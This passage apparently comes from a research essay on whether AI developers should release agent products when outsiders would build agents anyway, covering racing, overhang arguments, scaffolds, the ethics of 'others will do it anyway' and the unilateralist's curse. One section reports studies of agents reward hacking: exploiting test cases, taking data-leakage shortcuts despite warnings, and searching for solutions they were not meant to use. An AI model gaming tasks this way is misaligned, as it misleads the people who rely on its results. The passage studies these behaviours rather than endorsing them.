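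So a developer acting alone can justify a release more easily than all developers acting together could. Each can cite the others as a reason to release, which makes a general answer difficult. In comparisons that ran the same model in two agents, *k* ranged from about 1.5 to 6.5 where the first-party agent was safer, but in some tests it was not safer. The evidence is so imprecise that the same release could be judged harmful or helpful, depending on which test and which guess about users one prefers.

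### Did the developers hurry each other?

A developer's release may also increase adoption indirectly, by making its rivals release sooner. Amodei comes close to conceding this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices put pressure on the others. The strategy works better for the leading company, he writes, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He is referring to AI development as a whole, and gives no example of a rival releasing an agent early.

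Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that the first release hastened the second. By November, OpenAI was reportedly planning a January launch, and it had to train a model for Operator, so the project had probably begun before Anthropic's release. OpenAI also reportedly delayed Operator over prompt injection, which suggests that catching up was not its only concern. Its staff complained about computer use, but none seems to have said that Anthropic's release changed their schedule.

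The later pairs are similar. Codex's command-line version followed Claude Code, which it closely resembled. ChatGPT Work followed Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes ChatGPT Work's early success as a boost to OpenAI's efforts to keep pace with Anthropic. This is good evidence of rivalry, but it is a journalist's account of the motive and does not establish how much later ChatGPT Work would have appeared without Cowork.

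Anthropic reacted much faster in July 2026, extending a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing seven million users. 董 presents this as a response that OpenAI forced. A gap of a few hours is much less likely to be a coincidence than a gap of several months, although Anthropic may have been reacting to GPT-5.6 itself and not to the user count. Either way, it responded by making an existing agent cheaper to use, so rivalry can increase adoption without any new release.

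Jo and Meta admitted most clearly that they had been influenced, in both cases by OpenClaw, an outsider's agent. If outsiders' agents can lead companies to move faster, as OpenClaw did with Jo, a developer that holds back does not necessarily slow its rivals.

### What a six-week delay in training achieves

Forecasters have modelled the effect of one developer's restraint in a related case, the training of a new model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as explaining that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because America's leading AI companies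 are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, but thought this slightly too low.

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. The forecasters add a restraint to the model, work out how much later certain abilities arrive, and report the median of a wide range of outcomes. They estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run sets those abilities back by only a few days, because its staff can keep looking for better methods and the run that starts in January can presumably use whatever they find.

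A much shorter delay has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period of rapid automation, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This wait applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

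Even that effect is limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

All of these numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether research will be valuable in practice, a skill that is hard to measure and so hard to train. The slower rate moved the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a far larger shift than any of the delays above.

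In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish between rules that delay only a company's internal use of its models and rules that also delay external use. Withholding an agent product is the reverse of an internal delay, because customers wait while the developer's own researchers keep using the agent. This should slow capabilities progress even less than postponing a training run would, at least at first.

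Holding back an agent could slow adoption substantially. Suppose an employer needs three months to approve a new agent. If the developer releases it six weeks late, the employer also approves it six weeks late, and research done in the meantime doesn't make up the lost time. The employer can avoid this delay by buying a similar agent from someone else. Outsiders can build one on a model that Anthropic already sells, although they can't carry out a training run that Anthropic has postponed.

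Withholding a product also costs the developer money. Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of over $14 billion by June 2026, and without it Anthropic would have had less to spend on computing power. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't capture this, because it assumes computing power grows at a fixed rate. The lost revenue would probably take a year or two to affect computing power, since companies order chips and data centres well in advance.

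### Organisations may set the pace

The employer's three months are an example of what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call a bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than capability, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

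Shopping fits this view well. Operator could fill a basket in January 2025, yet 송 reports that AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday in 2026, when ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. This may be partly because shops and other websites have to cooperate. Reddit and many other sites were blocking AI agents when Operator launched, and a better model or an earlier release would not have ended those blocks.

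People also need to know enough about a task to direct an agent. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task. Claude also looked for firm evidence that the session had succeeded, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users with at least intermediate expertise succeeded in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs succeeded 29% of the time.

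The growth of Codex is harder to reconcile with the idea that organisations adopt slowly. Codex gained millions of users within days of a new model's release, and by late August OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses had risen about 50% since the start of the quarter. Some companies can evidently move fast. But an employee can start using Codex in a minute without their employer changing its processes, and some of the extra revenue may have come from existing customers using OpenAI's products more.

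If Kapoor and colleagues are right, an agent's release date matters less than both sides of the argument tend to assume, but it may still matter who releases it. They say that people can study bottlenecks and sometimes remove them, and a developer can remove some by offering a contract, controls for the IT department and support when the agent makes a mistake. An employer that bans platforms like OpenClaw by default might not have even started its approval process for an outsider's agent a year after the agent's release.

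## Would waiting make the change more sudden?

If a developer holds back its agents but keeps training better models, the first agent it releases will be much more capable than one it could have released earlier. In October 2024 Claude failed most of the tasks in OSWorld, and by August 2026 it completed most of those in a revised version. If nobody had built agents in between, people would have gone straight from chatbots to the later kind of agent. The gap between what models could do as agents and what people use them for is called an agent overhang. Some people think avoiding one is a reason to build agents early.

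### Plan A and Plan B

thezvi made this argument in April 2023, while AutoGPT was at the top of GitHub. His Plan A was for AI systems not to be agents at all. A superhuman model that only answered questions could explain how to build a fusion power plant without pursuing any goal of its own. But Plan A fails if people wrap code around the model, and he thought AutoGPT had settled whether they would. Plan B was to turn current models into agents straight away. People would then meet slightly better agents each year and get "fire alarms", warnings that come early enough for them to correct their mistakes.

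He was defending AutoGPT, an outsider's agent, and was glad that it was already using up some of the overhang. He did not argue that OpenAI had to sell an agent too.

Plan B also depends on people responding to the alarms, and thezvi was pessimistic about that. He predicted that testers would find abilities that everyone had said would rule out a release, and that the company would then add some safeguards, relax its standards and release the model anyway. He asked whether anyone would say in advance what would worry them. One possible answer was an agent that could make a profit by itself, not limited to small amounts.

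Some alarms have worked better than he expected. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests. But the companies could have run those tests without selling agents to anyone.

The 2024 forum post *llms as a planning overhang* explains why the first agents might be more capable than people used to imagine. If excellent planning models already exist when somebody builds a clumsy agent, the agent can use one of them to plan. People had pictured early agents as poor planners with about as much influence as an ordinary person. The post considers banning agents and promoting question-answering tools, but predicts that people would make agents anyway. It tentatively suggests the reverse, speeding up agents and slowing down the planners. This is hard to do when one model fills both roles. The Claude model that plans a holiday in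 a chat window also runs Claude Code, so Anthropic can't easily improve the agent while holding back the planner.

### Christiano's estimate

Later in 2023, Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center then housed the team that became METR, put rough numbers on the argument. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot, he thought the neglect would leave "dry tinder", meaning easy improvements that developers would make all at once when agents became profitable and investment rose sharply. Making some of those improvements early leaves fewer for later, so progress is faster now and slower afterwards.

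Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day today. Christiano guessed that this would slow progress by about half a day later, once the easy improvements had run out. Call this later slowdown *r*, so *r* is 0.5. Powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner overall, which looks like a loss.

But he thought a day would be worth more later. Researchers could study systems that more closely resembled the dangerous ones, and governments seem to respond mostly to what AI can already do. He guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two of today's days. If that value is *v*, and speeding up agents loses one day now but gains *r* days later, the net gain is *r* × *v* − 1 of today's days.

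| Days given back later (*r*) | Net gain if a later day is worth 2 (*v* = 2) | Net gain if a later day is worth 4 (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With Christiano's guesses, the gain is exactly zero. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, a range wide enough to change the answer from a clear loss to a clear gain. He also thought *v* could be much higher than 2 in many cases, which would favour speeding up.

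He called himself ambivalent, but tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, partly because he thought they were a safer kind of AI. He was hesitant about speeding up agents on purpose to improve safety, and strongly discouraged others from trying. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined in would make little difference. He used the estimate to argue for publishing what agents could and couldn't do, even if this helped people build better ones, so using it to justify launching a product goes further than he did.

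The estimate probably favors speeding up less now than it did in 2023. Christiano pointed out that *r* has to average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by a day just brings everything forward by a day. He expected *r* to be higher where investment was low and could easily grow later. Agents were like that in 2023, but by 2026 Claude Code alone was bringing in billions of dollars a year. If *r* has fallen to 0.1, for example, a later day would have to be more than ten times as valuable as a day now for speeding up to help. Some of this revenue also buys computing power, for which Christiano thought *r* was well below zero, meaning that faster progress now also speeds up later progress.

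Participants in *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research*, a January 2023 discussion, had a similar argument about ChatGPT. One guessed that it had done as much for AI capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Another view was that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out that March, less than four months after ChatGPT. If the second view is right, ChatGPT removed an overhang that would have lasted only a few more months, so it did little to make the change less sudden, though it may still have started the race a few months early.

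### The same gap as a reason for caution

*The Agency Overhang*, another forum post from the months after GPT-4's release, starts from the same gap and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as those needed to run a software company. It argues that GPT-4 was already better than people at many quick tasks and could become dangerous within weeks or months if it suddenly learned to plan and persist, whether that ability came from training or from a scaffold. The post concludes that making a model as strong as GPT-4 more agentic was already dangerous, and that rushing to do so "would just make us less safe".

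It recommends pausing large training runs and studying agents built on weaker models, beginning with GPT-3. Researchers would move to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only after showing that they understood the weaker ones. They would not publish results about what agents can do, and companies would stop customers from training models to work better in agent scaffolds.

Christiano disagreed most about secrecy. He thought the people pushing AI forward already had a good sense of what models could do, so published results would mainly inform everyone else, including governments. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration. They disagreed less about larger models. He wrote that if the right agent design could already make existing models transformative, the most important thing would be to notice this and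 slow down progress beyond GPT-4.

In practice, developers released agents and kept training larger models. This gave them some of the gradual experience that thezvi wanted, but much less time with each generation of agents than *The Agency Overhang* recommended. Plan B works better if models stay weak for a while.

*The Agency Overhang* also raised the concern that a model might improve its own scaffold. This would need little computing power, so limits on large training runs might not prevent it. The post said this was unlikely to be very useful yet, because models were far worse programmers than people. Three years later it had become useful, as *Self-Harness* (2026) shows. The paper describes a system that edits a scaffold in response to an agent's failures and keeps an edit only if a check finds that it doesn't make results worse elsewhere. On AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated apps,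 this raised the score of the open-weight model GLM-5 from 44.4% to 85.0% without changing the model, its tools or its budget. Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and test, including on tasks that the system had not used to design its edits.

GLM-5 had an ability that its original scaffold didn't bring out, and automated editing of the scaffold nearly doubled its score. This seems like the kind of unused ability that could make a later change more sudden. An outsider could make the same edits, since they don't require changing the model. How much a developer's strongest models could still gain this way depends on how they became agents.

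### Readable scaffolds or trained agents?

Christiano thought agents were a safer kind of AI because he expected people to build them roughly like AutoGPT. The model would handle small steps that a person could understand, and the scaffold would connect them through readable text. The model would choose each step by what a person was likely to consider sensible, so it would avoid plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody would have to give the whole system a measurable target. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before there was any serious reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

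Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that AutoGPT did not work and that he knew of no fair example in which splitting a task among several copies of a model beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers to train models end to end, by putting them in complicated environments and rewarding them for good results. The model would then do more of its planning internally, where nobody could read it. He thought this was the fastest way to build agents and among the worst for safety. In his view, Christiano should have supported only agents whose planning people could read, and said so.

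Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from human writing. He expected the advantage of written reasoning and tools over immediate answers to keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks, so that each part of the system saw only some of the information, would help about as much as written reasoning did. He expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference, and thought even models trained this way would keep using steps and tools that people could follow, at least superficially.

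Another commenter mentioned Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well using an elaborate scaffold. Its designers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that they mattered. The commenter argued that training an agent is expensive, so somebody will usually put together a passable scaffold first. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that scaffolds looked important because so few people could train the models. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the problem, it would use a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps a little scaffolding.

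Habryka's suspicion applies directly to outsiders. They work on scaffolds because a scaffold is usually the only part of the agent they can change, so their enthusiasm for scaffolds is weak evidence of where most of the unused ability is.

### How developers train agents now

Developers have mostly done what Habryka expected. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model works through many steps in a live software environment, calls tools, sees the results and receives rewards for finishing the task or for good intermediate steps. For a coding agent, the environment usually contains a copy of a software project, a description of a problem and a hidden set of tests (Gui, *Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). The model earns its reward by passing the tests. No person has to judge the work, so developers can train models this way on a very large scale.

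*GLM-5* (2026) gives a more specific example. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model on long interactions to improve its planning and its ability to correct itself. AutoGPT had earlier given GPT-4 a task list for the same purpose.

As models improved, elaborate scaffolds generally became less useful. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs. The table compares scores in a minimal scaffold with the scores developers reported using their own scaffolds.

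| Model | Minimal scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 |

The settings varied, and a model that already scores well has less room to improve. But *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found in controlled experiments that complex scaffolds generally helped stronger models less, although the decline was uneven among DeepSeek's models. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), the developers' scaffolds gave no advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of the tasks in an outsider's minimal scaffold, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 69.8% for Opus 5 in Claude Code. With only 53 tasks, the differences could be partly luck.

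Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano more directly. They gave agents machine-learning competitions to enter, usually with 24 hours and one graphics processor. Letting a model open files, run code and fix its own errors, rather than write a whole program without seeing it run, made a bigger difference than any other change they tested. They then added more machinery to the agent that could run code, but none of it helped significantly. These additions included strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to improve, helpers to delegate to, and several agents working in parallel.

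Some scaffolding seemed to hurt performance. A single agent did well enough to win a medal in 55.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message one another. With strong models, the single agent also matched or beat four specialised scaffolds published by other researchers. One of these scaffolds did better on average only with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and the difference in medals was within the margin of error. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models as coding agents "substitutes for the scaffolding that harnesses hand-design".

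So Habryka was largely right about where agents' abilities would come from. Christiano was right that trained agents would keep writing out much of their reasoning and using ordinary human tools such as the command line. His 50% bet on splitting up tasks is harder to judge. Delegation didn't help Brilliantov and colleagues' agent, but Ma and colleagues' division of work between three roles helped Qwen a great deal. That division also hid earlier mistakes from the part that did each job, which is close to what Christiano had in mind.

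A good scaffold can also save money even if it solves no more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task. But Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Halving the cost of an agent could suddenly increase its use, and outsiders can cut the cost this way without the developer's help.

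### Reward hacking came early

Serious reward hacking might have come late if developers had built agents the way Christiano expected, but it came early with the agents they did build. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites METR's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases in a preliminary evaluation. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, on the same day as Claude Code, when agents were still well short of human-level usefulness.

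The survey also cites a comparison that points to reinforcement learning as a cause. In one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same model using reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. According to the survey, this is one family of models under one test, and rates from different tests should not be pooled.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents artificial data and asked them to build predictive models. Each task contained a tempting shortcut. In one task, each source, such as a device, supplied many records, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's average result instead of learning the general pattern. Its model would then score very well on the public test but badly on a hidden test with new sources.

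About 57% of the runs involved reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no recorded experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against these shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%. It was 60.2% in the other half, where the agents had only been told to get the best public score and so were arguably doing as they were asked.

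Prasad and colleagues also moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their developers' scaffolds to OpenCode, a scaffold built by an outsider. GPT-5.4 cheated somewhat more and Sonnet somewhat less, but neither change was statistically significant. The tendency to cheat therefore seems to come mostly from the model, so an outsider who builds on one of these models gets that tendency along with the ability, whether or not the developer sells its own agent.

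Gui gave models 20 hard programming tasks in a sandbox with no internet access and no copy of the answer. Nearly every model searched for an existing solution anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where the answer was accidentally accessible. This is plausible, although Gui studied finished models and did not train any to test the explanation. If difficulty triggers the behaviour, it may become more common as people trust agents with harder work.

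Christiano could reasonably reply that he meant readable, scaffolded agents, and that developers built a different kind. But then his main reason for thinking agents were a safer kind of AI doesn't apply to most agents on sale. Without it, the case for speeding up agents depends mainly on the *r* and *v* estimate, which came to zero in 2023 and has probably become less favourable since.

The same findings give Plan B some support. Researchers discovered the problem while a typical failure was still a bad prediction or a wasted search, and they could read much of what the agents were doing. Six of the seven BaitBench agents wrote something showing they recognised the problem in most of the runs where they cheated. But Gui made these observations with a scaffold built for the study, which required access to the models. Developers could have provided that access without selling a finished agent.

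### Have outsiders already used up the overhang?

Plan B assumes that people will turn models into agents whatever the developers do. If outsiders can do this well, their work will use up the overhang, and a developer doesn't need to release an agent to do so. If they can't, because a good agent needs special training, the developer is holding back something outsiders can't quickly add. In both cases, the overhang is a weaker reason for a developer to release its own agent than it first appears.

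The risk of a sudden change is a better reason not to wait when outsiders can't build a good agent today but somebody could build one quickly later. For example, a rival might train its model to act, or the developer might change its mind after two years and release everything at once. In the second case, the developer could avoid the jump by releasing in steps, or by selling the trained model through its API and letting outsiders build the agents. OpenAI withheld Operator's model from the API for only about seven weeks, too short a time for much of an overhang to build up.

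Outsiders had barely reduced the overhang in 2023, since AutoGPT accomplished almost nothing. By 2026 their simple scaffolds got about as much out of the strongest models as Claude Code and Codex did, at least on tests. But people may still not use everything a good scaffold makes possible. A year after launching Claude Code, Anthropic still saw a "deployment overhang", and OpenClaw had just shown that people wanted a kind of agent the large companies were not selling.

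Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about “Claws”*, quotes Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, describing agents like OpenClaw as "a new layer on top of LLM agents". This layer handled scheduling, for example, and let the agent persist between tasks. One imitation, NanoClaw, had a core of only about 4,000 lines of code. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then been selling agents for about a year without providing this layer. An outsider built much of it in a couple of months, so the companies' own releases had not prevented a sudden change.

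Coding agents also seemed to improve suddenly, even though developers had released them early. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* reports Karpathy's view that coding with AI went from basically not working to basically working in December 2025, when Claude Code had been available for ten months. One person replied that the models' abilities hadn't changed in the previous two months and the models were only getting more attention. Another credited newer models with removing enough friction for agents to "Just Work".

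Because errors build up over a long task, a small improvement in reliability could explain much of this. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, getting 99% of its steps right instead of 95% raises its chance of finishing a 20-step task from about 36% to about 82%. A user might reasonably ignore the agent before this change and rely on it afterwards. Releasing agents early lets people see such a change coming, but it doesn't make the change more gradual.

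## When is "others will do it anyway" a good reason?

The claim that outsiders will build an agent anyway is a new use of an old excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way. According to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023), the Trump administration also used the argument in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

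If "others will do it anyway" is a good excuse, it excuses almost anything, because there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or a torturer. Few people accept it in those cases, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as Glover does, has to explain what is wrong with it.

### What a refusal changes

Some people who say they make no difference make a small one. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village still goes hungry, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Small risks spread over many users add up in the same way. If an agent gives each of a million people a one in 10,000 chance of losing their savings, about 100 people will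 lose them.

The scientist's excuse is harder to answer, because he says his choice makes no difference at all. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help, because a full description of the scientist's choice includes that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the amount of research would stay the same.

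He finds the side effects of refusing more promising. The scientist could do something useful instead, his refusal might make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects depend on who refuses, because most people attract little attention, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic attract much more attention than a hobbyist does, so the excuse is weaker for them even if outsiders would build exactly the same agent.

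Side effects aren't always decisive. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. He also discusses a principle he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may have to let a lie into the world but need not take part in it. A developer who followed this principle would refuse to sell a dangerous agent even if its customers then bought a more dangerous one. Glover objects that this can mean putting one's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

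### Replacement is usually partial

A standard reply to "my vote won't matter" is that a single vote has a small chance of deciding an election, so on average it makes some difference. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, explains why this reply fails when someone else would do the same thing anyway. If a replacement chemist is certain to take a weapons job, accepting it doesn't increase the chance that somebody does the work. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and points out that it is often incomplete. Someone who cuts their carbon emissions by a tonne probably reduces the world's emissions by less than a tonne, because other people burn some of the fuel instead.

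80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, once popularised this reasoning under the name "replaceability". A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations does less good than it appears if another surgeon would have performed many of them. The organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), it apologised for misleading people. It argued that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that taking a very harmful job still does a lot of harm even if replacement halves the effect.

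80,000 Hours also notes that the person who gets a job is often better at it than the runner-up. If the job is harmful, that is a reason to refuse it. A developer faces a similar problem, because the skill and reach that make its agent better than an outsider's also bring it more users.

Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that before claiming to make no difference, a seller has to know how much other suppliers can supply, when and at what price, not just that they exist. An additional supplier may lower the price, which lets a regime buy more weapons or spend the savings on something else. An AI developer would need to know the same things about outsiders. They might eventually offer a similar agent, but it could arrive a year later, cost more, or require skills that most of the developer's customers don't have.

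The seller also has to consider the evidence available before the sale. As Christensen argues, a sale that looked likely to cause harm was wrong on that evidence, even if another supplier later turns out to have been ready. So OpenClaw's popularity in 2026 can't justify OpenAI's decision to launch Operator in January 2025, when few people were using outsiders' browser agents.

### How much displacement is enough?

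The rule that the displacement share must exceed 1/*k* counts only direct harm. A simple model makes it easier to add other effects. Let *f* and *t* be the average harm per user of the first-party agent and a third-party agent, so that *k* = *t*/*f*, and let *d* be the displacement share. For each user, the release adds *f* units of harm and removes *d* × *t*.

As a made-up example, suppose *f* is 1 and *t* is 4, so the threshold is 25%. If a million people use the first-party agent, the totals are as follows.

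| Displacement share | Harm if the developer holds back | Harm if it releases | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | Adds 600,000 |
| 25% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| 40% | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | Removes 600,000 |

The first-party agent is equally safe in all three rows. A developer could test its agent perfectly and still not know whether releasing it would help, because that also depends on what its customers would otherwise do. The evidence on both relative risk and displacement is too weak to show which row describes a real agent.

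The model leaves out how outsiders respond to the release. If they copy the agent, or build on the model behind it, and this adds 0.5 units of harm for each first-party user, the release has to remove 1.5 units per user to break even. That raises the threshold to 37.5%. If the extra harm were more than 3 units, even a displacement share of 100% wouldn't be enough. But outsiders might copy the developer's safeguards instead. If that removed 0.2 units per user, the threshold would fall to 20%.

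The model also leaves out benefits. Suppose that using either agent is worth *b* units to the user. People who switch from a third-party agent already had this benefit, so the release adds it only for those who would otherwise have worked by hand. The release is then worthwhile if *d* is greater than (*f* − *b*)/(*t* − *b*), as long as *b* is less than *t*. With *b* at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 14%. Once *b* is greater than *f*, the release is worthwhile without any displacement, because the developer's agent does more good than harm even for people who would never have used an outsider's. This is the ordinary case for selling a product, and a developer who can make it doesn't need to mention outsiders. The release may still be unfair to other people, though. If an attacker takes over an agent that can read someone's inbox, everyone who has written to that person may suffer, although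 only the user got the benefit.

Lessons from the release also lower the threshold. If what the developer learns prevents 0.4 units of later harm per user, the release has to remove only 0.6 units now, so the threshold is 15%. The 0.4 units should include only harm prevented by lessons that the developer couldn't have learned from private tests or from its API customers.

| What the model includes | Threshold for *d* |
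|---|---|
| Direct harm only | 25% |
| Outsiders copy the agent, adding 0.5 units per user | 37.5% |
| Outsiders copy the safeguards, removing 0.2 units per user | 20% |
| Each agent user gains a benefit worth 0.5 units | About 14% |
| Lessons prevent 0.4 units of later harm per user | 15% |

Each row changes one thing, and no change is extreme. At a displacement share of 20%, the release does net harm if only direct harm counts, but also counting either the benefits or the lessons would be enough to justify it. Two people could therefore agree on how many users would have gone to outsiders and still disagree about the release.

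### The most optimistic builder decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why some outsider will often release an agent even if it is a bad idea. They consider a group in which each member can carry out a project alone. Everybody wants what is best for the world, but each member estimates the project's value with some random error. Each goes ahead if their own estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member determines whether the project happens.

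In their example, the project's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly judges the project worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Thousands of customers can build agents through an API. Even if an agent were so clearly harmful that only one builder in 740 would misjudge it, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 builders deciding independently would release it.

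This is a good reason to predict that others will do it anyway. But the prediction is not a reason to favour the agent, since the release the model predicts is one that most people have correctly judged to be harmful. Companies may be more likely to release a bad agent than the model predicts, because they also expect to make money. On the other hand, builders who read the same research will make some of the same mistakes, so 1,000 of them are less likely to include one who disagrees with the rest than 1,000 who judge independently.

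The curse should also worry a developer that is about to be the first to release a new kind of agent. If other companies could have released one and chose not to, the developer may be the one that has most underestimated the risk. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone become less willing to do so. They might share their evidence, hold a vote or ask themselves how a vote would go. They can also require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero.

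This advice fits the decision to release an agent first better than the decision to respond to someone else's release. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, while a developer that wants to displace outsiders' agents believes its own version would be safer. Once an outsider has released a dangerous agent, the developer has to compare its own agent with the outsider's, and the threshold model is more useful.

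Society already corrects for some excessive optimism. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials will check for dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three. He also thinks a large technology company has more reason to worry about it than a small one, because a large company can give a product to many people at once, and if they like it, governments will find it hard to remove later. By this reasoning, a large developer can't easily justify releasing agents by pointing out that small builders already do.

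Caution has downsides too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes a concession in the original paper that people who defied general opinion seem to have produced a lot of progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. OpenClaw could support either side, since it exposed many users to attack but also showed that people wanted such an agent.

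### When the argument defeats itself

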